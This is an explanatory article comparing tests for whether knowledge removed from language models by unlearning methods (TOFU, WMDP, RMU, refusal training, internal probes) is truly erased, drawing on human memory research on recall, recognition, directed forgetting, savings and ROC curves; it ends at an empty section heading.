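# Recall and Recognition Tests for Knowledge Removed from Language Models

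## What counts as removing knowledge, and how is what remains tested?

A large language model gets its knowledge from the text it trains on. Its knowledge of a rock band, for example, is stored somewhere in billions of numerical parameters (the weights), mixed with all its other knowledge, so nobody can delete it like a line in a file. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or expresses some chosen knowledge. Researchers then test whether the knowledge is gone, and the result depends a good deal on how they ask.

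Privacy was the first motive for removing knowledge from models. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, and many machine-learning researchers interpret it as also covering models trained on that data. That interpretation is still disputed, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024).

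Copyright became an issue later. In 2026 the Munich regional court ruled for GEMA, a German music collecting society, against the AI music company Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court treated memorisation in the model as an infringement separate from the songs the model produced. It reasoned that a model contains a copy of a work if people can get the original back out. A British court had ruled the other way in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. Suno's model makes music, not text, but under the Munich court's reasoning, a developer who only stops a model from reproducing a work on request may not have solved the legal problem.

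Another target for removal is hazardous knowledge, which could help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Developers mostly rely on training models to refuse requests for it, but attackers get around refusals with specially crafted prompts called jailbreaks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning is safer because a jailbroken model can't reveal knowledge it lacks. This argument holds only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

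### Leaving it out, or taking it out

One way to keep knowledge out of a model is to filter the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged the documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase, and the filtering pipeline used less than 1% as much computation as training. However, a developer has to decide what to leave out before training begins. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Models can also generalize from the remaining data to something close to what was left out. Bogen and colleagues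 give the example of a model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman, which might still draw something very like him.

Unlearning starts from an existing model, which makes it the only practical option when a complaint comes after training. It turns a *base model* into an *unlearned model*, which should lose the material in the *forget set* and keep the material in the *retain set*. A *reference model* is a comparable model that never trained on the forget set, so it shows how a model scores without that knowledge. The score is rarely zero, because a model that has never seen a fact will still pick it out of four options about a quarter of the time by guessing, and more often if the wrong options are implausible.

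TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), is one of two benchmarks that come up throughout this literature. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A model first learns all of them through extra training, then has to forget those about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, nothing else in the training data can mention them, and a copy of the model that learns only about the remaining authors makes a clean reference model.

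The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of expert-written, four-option questions on topics that border on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes a public set of 3,668. Researchers use WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge and to compare methods for removing it, but the options in some questions give away the answer.

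The two differ in how hard it is to get a proper reference model. WMDP concerns real knowledge, which a model picks up from ordinary text, so the reference model would have to be trained from scratch on filtered data. Few researchers can afford that. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are about the closest available.

### How unlearning methods work, and what they might leave behind

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, sort twelve methods into three families. They write the common problem as minimizing

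$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the first term falls as the model forgets the forget set $D_f$, the second rises as the model gets worse on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The families differ in the first term. (What Fan and colleagues call the reference model is the original one, the base model in the vocabulary used here.)

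The most direct unlearning methods push the model's outputs away from those of the base model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, adjusting the weights to make that text less probable. It easily goes too far, and Maini and colleagues saw models start producing gibberish after as few as two passes of unlearning. Gentler versions include gradient difference, which mixes in normal training on the retain set, and negative preference optimization, which treats the forget-set answers as bad examples to move away from. If such a method only suppressed a fact, the right answer would become improbable in the wordings used for unlearning, but the underlying association would survive and might surface under another wording. The right answer may not even become less probable. Maini and colleagues use "illusion of forgetting" to describe a model whose top answer has become wrong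 while the true answer keeps its earlier probability.

A second approach disrupts the model's internal representations. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden activations, which the next layer takes as input. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced under the name CUT, trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations close to a random vector. Its forget term is the squared distance $\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2$ between the activations $M_\theta(x)$ for a text $x$ and a scaled random vector $c\,u$. Later layers then receive something close to noise. If this only suppresses the facts, they are still in the weights, but the topic triggers a disturbance that keeps the model from using them. That disturbance could lower scores on every test that relies on the model's output, so agreement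 among those tests would not prove that any knowledge had been removed.

Refusal training teaches the model a new answer without directly targeting its internals. In the TOFU version, the model trains on the forget-set questions paired with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that refusal methods train on questions with answers, whereas methods that lower the probability of the material can train on running text, such as a biography. The refusal may therefore depend on the question format. Of the three families, this one would plausibly leave the most knowledge behind, since its objective rewards a new reply rather than the loss of the old fact. A test that does not call for a reply in words might bypass the refusal.

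Knowledge is *suppressed* if the model still stores it but does not express it, and *erased* if the model no longer stores it. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between the accessibility of a memory and its availability. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why even a thorough check of the outputs may not tell suppression from erasure.

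At each step, the model's last layer computes $WR + b$ to turn its final hidden state $R$ into one score per word of the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so if moving $R$ along a direction $v$ adds the same amount to every score, the output doesn't change. The hidden state can then encode an answer along $v$ without affecting the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ to measure how far $W$ is from meeting this condition exactly. They show that the output contains at most $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$ information about the answer $S$, where $\mu_S$ is the average position of the hidden state along $v$ when the answer is $S$. Their lower bound on the information in the hidden state does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so when $\varepsilon$ is zero, the hidden state can still contain information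 about the answer even though the output contains none.

This proves that such a model could exist, for a single step of text generation and under convenient assumptions about noise. Experiments are needed to determine whether real unlearning methods produce anything like it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also allows for an intermediate case, in which unlearning weakens knowledge inside the model without removing it, so that someone might recover part of it.

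### One fact, four tests

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model never stored a fact (an empty shelf) or stored it but failed to reach it (a lost key). *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Suppose a developer has tried to remove this fact from a model. The four usual kinds of test can be used to check what remains, as follows.

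| Test | What the evaluator supplies | What the model must add |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" | The name "Oasis", out of everything it could write |
| Multiple choice | The same question, with A. Blur, B. Oasis, C. Pulp, D. The Stone Roses | A reason to prefer Oasis to the other three, and the letter B |
| Cloze scoring | The question followed by one band's name, repeated for each band | A higher probability for "Oasis" than for the other names |
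| Internal probe | The question, and a decoder trained on other facts | Activations from which the decoder can read "Oasis" |

The *free-response test* is a recall test, and it reveals the least about the answer. Its weakness is that a model can fail in several ways, such as wrongly naming Blur, declining to answer, or producing nonsense. The evaluator must look more closely to tell whether the model has lost the fact or learned to withhold it. The evaluator also chooses whether to give the club and ask for the band or give the band and ask for the club, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

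A *multiple-choice test* measures recognition. The answer is on the page, so a model may pick it from a faint association, or by luck one time in four. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) note that the model also has to read all the options and translate its choice into a letter. When they compared ways to track models during training, cloze scoring gave the more useful signal for small models, while multiple choice became competitive for larger ones. An unlearned model could fail the Oasis question while still knowing the answer, if the procedure damaged its ability to handle lettered lists. Li and colleagues treat failed recognition as evidence of absence, taking a low WMDP score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to assist with misuse.

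*Cloze scoring* keeps the candidates but never shows them as options. The evaluator attaches each name to the question in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its pieces, or tokens:

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j}),$$

where $x$ is the question and $a_i^j$ is the $j$-th token of candidate $i$. The highest total wins. Each token's probability takes the earlier tokens of the same name as given, so once "The Stone" is in place, "Roses" is hardly a test of anything.

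Raw totals also favour short names, because every extra token lowers the sum. Evaluators can correct for that by dividing by the length. A model that knew nothing about the Boardwalk might also rank Oasis first because the name comes up so often. One remedy is to subtract the log-probability that the name has without the question.

TOFU uses a related method that compares the unlearned model with the reference model. For each question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right one, adjusting for length. They then use a standard statistical test (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) to compare the distributions of these ratios in the two models. If the test finds no significant difference, the forgetting counts as good. The goal is to resemble a model that was never trained on the material, which is more sensible than aiming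 for the lowest possible score.

The word "cloze" has two meanings in these papers. The older one comes from the cloze test in education, which Wilson Taylor devised in the early 1950s by deleting words from a passage and asking readers to restore them, as *Mask and Cloze* (2022) recounts. "Oasis played its first gig at the ____" is a cloze item in that sense, and a model that has to write the missing word is doing recall. The other meaning, ranking supplied answers by probability, entered language-model evaluation with GPT-3, according to *OLMES* (2024). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) combined elements of both, using sentences with a missing word but scoring models by how high the true word ranked in a fixed vocabulary. From here on, *fill-in-the-blank test* means producing the missing words, and *cloze scoring* means ranking candidates.

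An *internal probe* tests the model's activations instead of its own answer. For their version, Reisizadeh and colleagues train a small decoder on part of the forget set to turn the activations at one layer into answers, then test it on questions from the rest. The two sets of questions must be separate because a decoder trained on the Boardwalk question could have learned to say "Oasis" itself, and its success would not show that the model still held the answer.

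Reisizadeh and colleagues print one case in which two of these tests disagree. The question, from a benchmark of news articles, asks in what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a certain stag party, and the answer is 2005. Three models, each unlearned by a different method, answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders reading a layer a little below the output produced 2005 for all three. The example is hand-picked, and a year is not especially hard to guess, but it shows why the choice of test matters. Those models might satisfy someone who worries about what a chatbot tells its users, but not someone who wants the information out of the weights.

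## What have memory experiments on people shown about recall and recognition?

Psychologists faced the problem of telling lost memories from ones a person can't retrieve decades before anyone built a language model. In a typical experiment, someone studies a list of words and later can't produce some of them. Experimenters can't directly check whether those words are still in memory, so they change the test and see how the score changes.

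### A hint brings words back

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, played lists of nouns to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each list had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words per category. The category name came before its words, as in "weapons—bomb, cannon", but the students only had to remember the words. Half of each class then wrote down what they could remember on blank numbered lines, while the other half did so in booklets that listed the category names. No student knew beforehand what the test would look like, so both halves had learned the same material in the same way, and any difference in their scores had to come from retrieval.

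The category names helped most on the longest list with one word per category. They added 19.8 words on average there, raising the score from about 16 to about 35. They made no reliable difference on the 12-word list with three categories, presumably because three categories are easy to remember without help. The students with blank lines then tried again with the category names. Their scores rose on every list except the three-category one, but stayed slightly below those of the students who had seen the names from the start.

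A student who reads "weapons" may write "bomb" without remembering it from the list, so Tulving and Pearlstone used published word-association norms to estimate how often that would happen. On one 24-word list where the cues helped relatively little, students with cues wrote 3.1 more words than students without them, counting mistakes. About 0.16 of those extra words should have been correct by luck. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words, so guessing explains about a tenth of it.

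The extra words came from whole categories that students would have missed without the category names as cues. Once students had recalled at least one word from a category, they recalled 2.32 words from it on average (on the lists with two or four words per category), and this average was the same with and without cues. The cues therefore did not help them recall more words within a category.

Tulving and Pearlstone described these results with two terms. An item is *available* if it is still in memory, and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it with the cues at hand. If a new cue helps someone recall an item, the item was available all along. Failure to recall it is much weaker evidence that the item is gone, because a better cue might have worked. Tulving and Pearlstone noted, however, that some words might have decayed.

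The researchers chose not to give the students a recognition test because students would see the whole word and only have to say whether it was on the list. A student might pass without having stored enough to produce the word. With the category name "weapons" as a cue, the student still has to come up with "cannon".

Accessibility can also change when the cues stay the same. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment where people studied a list of words and then tried to recall it three times in a row. Only about half the words were recalled all three times. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a person can't recall a word, and even weaker evidence that the word is no longer in memory.

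### Is recognition always the easier test?

People usually do better on recognition tests than on recall tests. In the early 1970s Walter Kintsch, and John Anderson and Gordon Bower, developed versions of an explanation known as *generate-and-recognize theory*. On this view recall takes two steps. You first search memory for candidate words, and then you check each candidate to decide whether it was on the list. A recognition test supplies the candidate, so only the check remains. In symbols,

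$$P(\text{recall}) = P(\text{generate}) \times P(\text{recognize} \mid \text{generated}).$$

The first factor can't be greater than one, so if people check a word from their own search the same way they check a word on a test sheet, recall can never be better than recognition. The theory makes an even stronger prediction about individual words, which is that people should recognize any word they can recall. The theory also fits Tulving and Pearlstone's result, since a category name makes it easier to generate the right candidates.

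People sometimes do better at recall than at recognition. This contradicts the logic Olson describes in *Encoding Specificity*, in which recall has to get information through two bottlenecks and recognition through only one, so recall can't work better. Tulving, in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they got through the whole list perfectly twice, and then tested whether they recognized the second word of each pair. They failed to recognize about 10% of these words. His explanation was that the first word of a pair could be a better cue for the second word than the second word was for itself.

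Tulving and Donald Thomson published a more striking case in 1973. People studied words next to weakly related ones, such as CHAIR next to "glue". The experimenters then gave them strongly related words they hadn't studied, such as "table", and asked them to write down whatever these brought to mind. Naturally, many people wrote "chair". They then had to go through their own answers and mark any words from the original list, and they picked out only about a quarter of the list words they had written. Finally the experimenters gave them the original cues, such as "glue", and they recalled more than 60% of the list words. People had thus generated a word, failed to recognize it, and then recalled it a few minutes later. (Some of this could be caution about marking a word as old, which is one reason psychologists turned to ROC curves.)

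Tulving and Thomson explained this with *encoding specificity*, the principle that a cue helps only if it matches what the person stored when they studied the item. Someone who studies CHAIR next to "glue" may think of a broken leg that needs mending. If "table" later brings "chair" to mind, they are thinking of dining furniture, which doesn't remind them of the broken leg. An earlier experiment had found that strong associates people had not seen during study helped them no more than having no cue.

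Defenders of generate-and-recognize theory reasonably replied that memory might hold separate entries for the two senses of "chair", so the recognition test may have tested the wrong one. Later experiments with the surnames of famous people support this. People often failed to recognize common surnames, such as Cooper, that they could recall. The failure rate was only 1.4% for names like Kierkegaard, which most people connect with only one person. So people can fail to recognize a word they can recall, but this seems to depend heavily on whether the word can bring more than one thing to mind.

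The two tests may also call for different information. In *Encoding Processes in Recognition and Recall*, Tversky showed people pictures with words and told them which kind of test to expect. They did better on the test they expected. Linking the details within an item helped recognition, while linking the items to each other helped recall. An older idea was that recognition simply needs less information, so a half-learned word would pass a recognition test and fail a recall test. If the tests instead need different information, it makes little sense to treat one as always more sensitive. Recognition is more sensitive when the item itself is a good cue, but a recall cue can do better if it brings back how the person originally thought about the item.

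### Traces that only relearning reveals

The oldest laboratory measure of memory doesn't ask people to remember anything. Hermann Ebbinghaus, whose 1885 book appeared in English as *Memory*, learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then learned the same lists again. If relearning took less effort, something must have survived. He called the difference *savings*, which we can write as

$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_1 - T_2}{T_1} \times 100\%,$$

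where $T_1$ is the time or number of trials needed at first and $T_2$ the number needed later. A list that took ten trials the first time and five the second would show savings of 50%. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the work with one person, who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists after delays of between 20 minutes and 31 days. The results were similar to the original ones.

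Savings are hard to compare with other scores. For example, it's unclear whether 50% savings on a list shows more or less memory than recalling six words out of ten. The psychologist Thomas Nelson avoided this problem in 1971 by looking at individual items. People learned pairs of numbers and nouns and came back later for a recall test. They then relearned some of the pairs they had missed, along with new pairs that Nelson made by shuffling the numbers and nouns from the other missed pairs. Since all the numbers and nouns were equally old, any advantage for the unchanged pairs had to come from the old association. In 1978 he found such an advantage even for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognized.

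Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, suspected that this experiment had favoured savings. Nelson's participants had learned the pairs for a recall test, and he had also measured relearning by recall, so only the recognition test differed in form from the original learning. The Groningers instead had 35 students learn 20 pairs, such as 17–QUEEN, for a recognition test, until they had recognized each pair correctly once. Two to four weeks later, the students tried to recall the nouns, and then to match all 20 numbers with all 20 nouns on a sheet. They recalled fewer than 20% of the pairs, and recognized only about 12 to 16% of those they had failed to recall.

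The students then studied the old and shuffled pairs once. Among pairs that they had neither recalled nor recognized, they now recalled 38.3% of the unchanged ones within eight seconds, compared with 25.3% of the shuffled ones. For pairs that they had recognized but not recalled, the gap was much larger, 60.0% compared with 27.3%, as you'd expect if those pairs had left stronger traces.

The 13-point gap for the unrecognized pairs is fairly reliable, with about 250 pairs on each side, although it shrank to 7 points and only just reached statistical significance when students could take as long as they liked. It is less clear what "unrecognized" means. On a matching sheet, one wrong match can use up the noun that belongs to another pair, so students might have recognized some of these pairs on an easier test. The Groningers concluded that memory can hold traces too weak for recognition. They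 also suggested that restudying a pair might bring back a forgotten link, such as the gold rush of 1849 for 49–MONEY.

People seem to retain some of the meaning of what they forget. In *The Six R's of Remembering*, MacLeod describes his own experiment in which people learned number–word pairs, some with French words and some with English. Weeks later, those who had forgotten 27–maison learned 27–house as easily as they relearned pairs that had stayed the same. He also found savings for pictures that people no longer recognized, but only when he tested them with recall after relearning. The Groningen researchers had also found savings with a recognition test, so it isn't clear how much the effect depends on the type of final test.

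*Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) probably covers the longest retention interval anyone has tested. Richard Atkinson, a co-author, memorized lists of adjectives for his doctoral research in 1954. After 67 years he relearned some of the words in their old order and some in a scrambled order, without knowing which was which. He correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words per trial in the old order and 1.6 in the scrambled order, and he didn't notice that any of the words came from his dissertation. The result comes from one man tested on two days, and Maxcey and colleagues present it as only suggestive.

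### What happens when people try to forget

In the experiments described so far, people forgot unintentionally, but in research on *directed forgetting* the experimenter tells them to forget. Geiselman, Bjork and Fishman (1983), in *Disrupted Retrieval in Directed Forgetting*, had 64 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, listen to 48 short nouns. The students had to learn every other word ("learn hand") and only rate the words in between for pleasantness ("judge boat"). Halfway through, half the students were told that the list so far had been practice and that they should forget the words they had learned, while the others were told to keep remembering them. After three minutes of reasoning problems, some students tried to recall all the words, including the "practice" ones. The rest saw the 48 words mixed with 48 new ones and answered yes or no to each.

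The instruction to forget lowered recall of words from the first half of the list and raised recall of words from the second half. It made no significant difference on the recognition test. Each group had only about 16 students, so a small drop in recognition could have gone unnoticed, but the contrast with recall was large.

The instruction to forget also weakened students' memory of when they had heard the words they did recall. Of the learned words from the first half, students who had kept trying to remember placed 92% in the correct half of the list, while those who had tried to forget placed only 63% there. Those who had tried to forget also recalled these words in an order much less like the one in which they had heard them (the correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.72 for the other students).

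The instruction to forget also lowered recall of the words the students had rated for pleasantness, though by less. Nobody had asked them to learn or forget those words, which suggests that they weren't simply withholding words they remembered. MacLeod (1999), in *The item and list methods of directed forgetting*, tested this more directly by offering people 50 cents for each additional "forgotten" word they could produce. They produced almost none.

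Bjork and Bjork (1996), in *Continuing Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*, tested the same kind of forgetting with word fragments, which are words with some letters missing. Their 48 students completed 74% of the fragments when they had tried to forget the word, 81% when they had tried to remember a comparable word, and about 26% when the word hadn't been on the list. The 7-point gap was not statistically significant, and Bjork and Bjork concluded that the forgotten words were at essentially full strength in memory. The data don't rule out a small loss, but most of the benefit of having seen the words clearly survived.

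They also found that a test can undo the forgetting. Normally, forgetting the first half of a list stops it from interfering with the second half. In one experiment, students took a recognition test on the second half before trying to recall it, and the wrong options included four of the 16 forgotten words. Afterwards, the interference was as strong as on lists where the same students had kept trying to remember the first half, as if all of it had become accessible again. Neither a recognition test without forgotten words nor completing a few fragments of forgotten words had this effect. So the order of the tests can affect the results.

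Psychologists still disagree about why this happens. Geiselman and colleagues, and later Bjork and Bjork, favour the theory that trying to forget inhibits access to the first half of the list, but seeing a word again restores it. Another theory is that the instruction to forget changes people's mental context. The context at the final test is then more like that of the second half, which makes the first half harder to recall. Recognition depends less on context, so it stays intact. MacLeod prefers a simpler explanation, that people stop rehearsing the last few words of the first half. He points out that recall drops most for those words.

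Rehearsal doesn't easily explain the results for words that students only rated, because the students had no reason to rehearse them. Abel (2021) mentions this problem and a second one, that less rehearsal should also have hurt recognition. Recognition does suffer in another version of the experiment, where an instruction to remember or forget follows each word. People can then wait for the instruction before trying to learn the word, so a word they are told to forget may never be stored well. Researchers usually take a loss in both recall and recognition as a sign of weak storage, and a loss in recall alone as a sign of trouble with retrieval.

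The instruction to forget sometimes hurts recognition too. *Where is the forgetting with list-method directed forgetting in recognition?* reports three experiments that made recognition depend more on context, through the choice of words or of the test, and the instruction hurt recognition in all three. This fits the context theory. It also suggests that earlier studies may have found intact recognition partly because of the kind of test they used.

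### Word fragments in people with amnesia

The gap between tests can be much wider in people with brain damage. Elizabeth Warrington and Lawrence Weiskrantz reported in *Nature* in 1970 on patients with amnesia who had studied lists of words. The patients did much worse than other people at both recalling and recognizing the words. But when they saw only fragments of the words, or the first few letters, they produced about as many of the studied words as the others did. The recognition test alone would have suggested that the patients had retained little from the lists.

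Later researchers also found that the same letters can serve as two different tests, depending on the instructions. Patients do about as well as other people when asked for the first word that comes to mind, but worse when asked to use the letters as a reminder of the list. Their success with the fragments shows that recently seeing a word made it easier to produce, not that they remembered studying the list. To establish this, experimenters have to compare these words with ones the patients had not just seen.

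### From lists to facts

Nearly all these experiments test whether people remember encountering something on a particular occasion. A student who fails to recall "cow" from a list still knows what a cow is. Psychologists call memory for such occasions *episodic* and general knowledge of facts *semantic*, as Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* explains. "Recognition" means something different for each. In a word-list test, all the options may be familiar words, and the person has to identify which ones were on the list. A factual question requires the person to decide which option is true, and they may do this by reasoning or elimination without ever having learned the answer.

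The methods used with word lists can also test general knowledge, though the numerical results may not transfer as easily. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) asked general-knowledge questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" For questions people failed to answer, they then tested recognition, relearning and perceptual identification to see how well people could predict their own later performance. The experiments on Cooper and Kierkegaard also tested general knowledge, and people sometimes failed to recognize a name that they could recall. But people meet most well-known facts many times and in many settings, so no single cue from the original occasion matters as much as "glue" did for CHAIR. Large reversals of that kind are therefore probably less common for facts than for words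 on a list.

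## Can ROC curves tell familiarity from recollection?

Recognition scores depend on caution as well as memory, which may partly explain why people often failed to mark "chair" as a list word. Psychologists use the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, to measure how well people can tell old items from new ones, independent of how readily they say "old". Some psychologists also use its shape to infer what kind of memory people relied on.

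Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, retells the psychologist George Mandler's example of seeing your butcher on a bus. You feel sure you know the man but can't place him. This is *familiarity*, a graded sense of having met something before. If you then remember the shop, that is *recollection*, the retrieval of specific details about an earlier encounter. Psychologists still disagree about whether familiarity and recollection are separate processes or just weaker and stronger memories, and much of the argument has been about ROC curves.

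### From confidence ratings to a curve

In an old/new recognition test, people study a list, then see the studied (*old*) items mixed with *new* ones and call each item old or new. The *hit rate* is the share of old items they call old, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of new items they call old. *Recognition Memory* (Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell, 2022) gives an example of two groups who studied pictures. Group A has a hit rate of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.35, while group B has 0.60 and 0.10. Group A called more of the studied pictures old, but it also called more of the new ones old, so its members may just be more willing to say "old".

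One pair of rates per group isn't enough to settle this. The experimenter also needs to know how each group would do with a stricter or looser standard. A single test can show this if the experimenter asks for confidence ratings. Here are some made-up ratings of 100 old and 100 new words.

| Rating | Old words | New words | Hit rate so far | False-alarm rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure old | 16 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
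| Probably old | 34 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Maybe old | 19 | 15 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Maybe new | 15 | 19 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Probably new | 9 | 19 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Sure new | 7 | 31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns add up the ratings from the top. If only "sure old" counts as calling a word old, the hit rate is 0.16 and the false-alarm rate is 0.02. If "probably old" counts too, they rise to 0.50 and 0.16, and they keep rising until every word counts as old. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each row gives the ROC curve. For someone guessing, the two rates are equal in every row, so the points lie on the diagonal. Better memory lifts the curve towards the top left corner, while a change in the standard for calling a word old only moves a person along the curve.

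The *area under the curve* measures how well someone tells old words from new ones overall, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. It is also the accuracy you'd expect on a two-option *forced choice* test, where people see one old and one new word and pick the old one. If you pair each of the 100 old words in the table with each of the 100 new ones and choose whichever has the higher rating, tossing a coin for ties, you can expect to be right on 7,497 of the 10,000 pairs. This matches the area under the curve when the points in the table are joined with straight lines, which is 0.7497.

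This works in general because an old word beats a new word of strength $x$ whenever its own strength is above $x$. The chance of that is the hit rate $H(x)$ of someone who calls everything stronger than $x$ old. Averaging over all the new words gives

$$P(\text{correct}) = \int H(x)\, f_{\text{new}}(x)\, dx = \int_0^1 H \, dF = \text{area},$$

where $f_{\text{new}}$ is the distribution of strengths among new words and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. (The middle step holds because moving the standard past $x$ changes $F$ by $f_{\text{new}}(x)\,dx$.)

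Forced choice largely removes the effect of caution, because both cautious and bold people only have to compare two words and pick the stronger one. A person might still favour the word on the left when unsure, but the experimenter can offset this by putting the old word on each side equally often. But forced choice gives only one number, and two curves with quite different shapes can have the same area. Yonelinas and colleagues generally prefer old/new tests with ratings for this reason.

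### The simplest model, and why it fails

Signal detection theory offers an explanation of where the curve comes from. In its simplest version, the *equal-variance model*, every word on the test produces some amount of memory strength. The strengths of new words follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Studying a word adds the same amount, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), to its strength, which shifts the whole distribution to the right without changing its width. People call a word old if its strength is above their *criterion*, $c$. So

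$$F = \Phi(-c), \qquad H = \Phi(d' - c),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. Here $d'$ measures *sensitivity*, or how well someone can tell old from new, and $c$ measures how much evidence they require. The experimenter can recover sensitivity from a single pair of rates as $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. I.e., $z$ turns a proportion back into a number of standard deviations. The ratings in the table come from this model with $d' = 1$. "Sure old" corresponds to a criterion of 2, and "probably old" to a criterion of 1.

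For the two groups who studied pictures, $d'$ is about 1.16 for A and 1.53 for B. If the model is right, B seems to have the better memory despite having fewer hits.

The equal-variance signal detection model implies that $z(H) = d' + z(F)$, where $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, so plotting the two rates as $z$ values should give a straight line with a slope of exactly 1. The measured slope is usually lower. Yonelinas (1994), in *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that it was often much lower, commonly 0.7 or 0.8. *Greater target or lure variability?* reports more recent experiments, with average slopes of about 0.75 for faces and between 0.47 and 0.71 for words. When the rates are plotted as proportions, a slope below 1 produces a lopsided curve whose left end is higher than the model predicts.

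This matters even to someone who only wants to know which group remembers more. A single line with a slope of 0.58 passes through the points for both A and B. If that is the true shape of their curves, the groups have equally good memories and differ only in caution. This is why Yonelinas and colleagues insist on measuring the whole curve.

### Two ways to tilt the line

Yonelinas's explanation for the lopsided curve is that people sometimes recollect. In his *dual-process model*, familiarity works exactly as in the equal-variance model. In addition, people recollect something about a studied word with probability $R$, and when they do, they confidently call it old however strict their criterion is. If recollection fails, they fall back on familiarity. He treats the two processes as independent and assumes that people don't recollect new words, so

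$$H = R + (1 - R)\,\Phi(d' - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-c).$$

Here is what this does to the hit rate when $d' = 1$.

| Criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate if $R = 0$ | Hit rate if $R = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| $c = 1$ | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| $c = 2$ | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Recollection adds only 5 points to the hit rate at the laxest criterion in the table but 25 at the strictest, because it only helps with words that familiarity alone would have missed, and a strict criterion leaves more of those. With even stricter criteria, the hit rate would level off at 0.3 instead of falling to zero. Recollection therefore mostly affects the left end of the curve, where people say "old" only when they are very sure.

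The rival explanation keeps a single scale of strength but lets old words vary more than new ones. In this *unequal-variance model*, the old words have a mean strength of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$:

$$H = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d - c}{\sigma}\right), \qquad F = \Phi(-c).$$

In $z$ values this gives a straight line with a slope of $1/\sigma$, so a slope of 0.8 means old words have a standard deviation of 1.25. A wider distribution has more very strong words, which also raises the left end of the curve.

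In principle the two models can be told apart because the unequal-variance line is straight in $z$ values, while the dual-process line bends slightly upwards, like part of a U. In the example with $R = 0.3$, the dual-process line's slope is about 0.61 between the criteria of 2 and 1 and about 0.84 between the criteria of 1 and 0. But it takes very good data to distinguish the models. An unequal-variance model with $d = 1.64$ and $\sigma = 1.38$ gives hit rates of 0.88, 0.68 and 0.40 at criteria of 0, 1 and 2, all within 3 percentage points of the dual-process figures. Yonelinas acknowledged the problem in his original paper. The bend is easy to see only if recollection is strong, familiarity is weak and the false-alarm rates cover a wide range. The points at the ends of the curve matter most, but they are often based on few responses.

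### The case for a separate process

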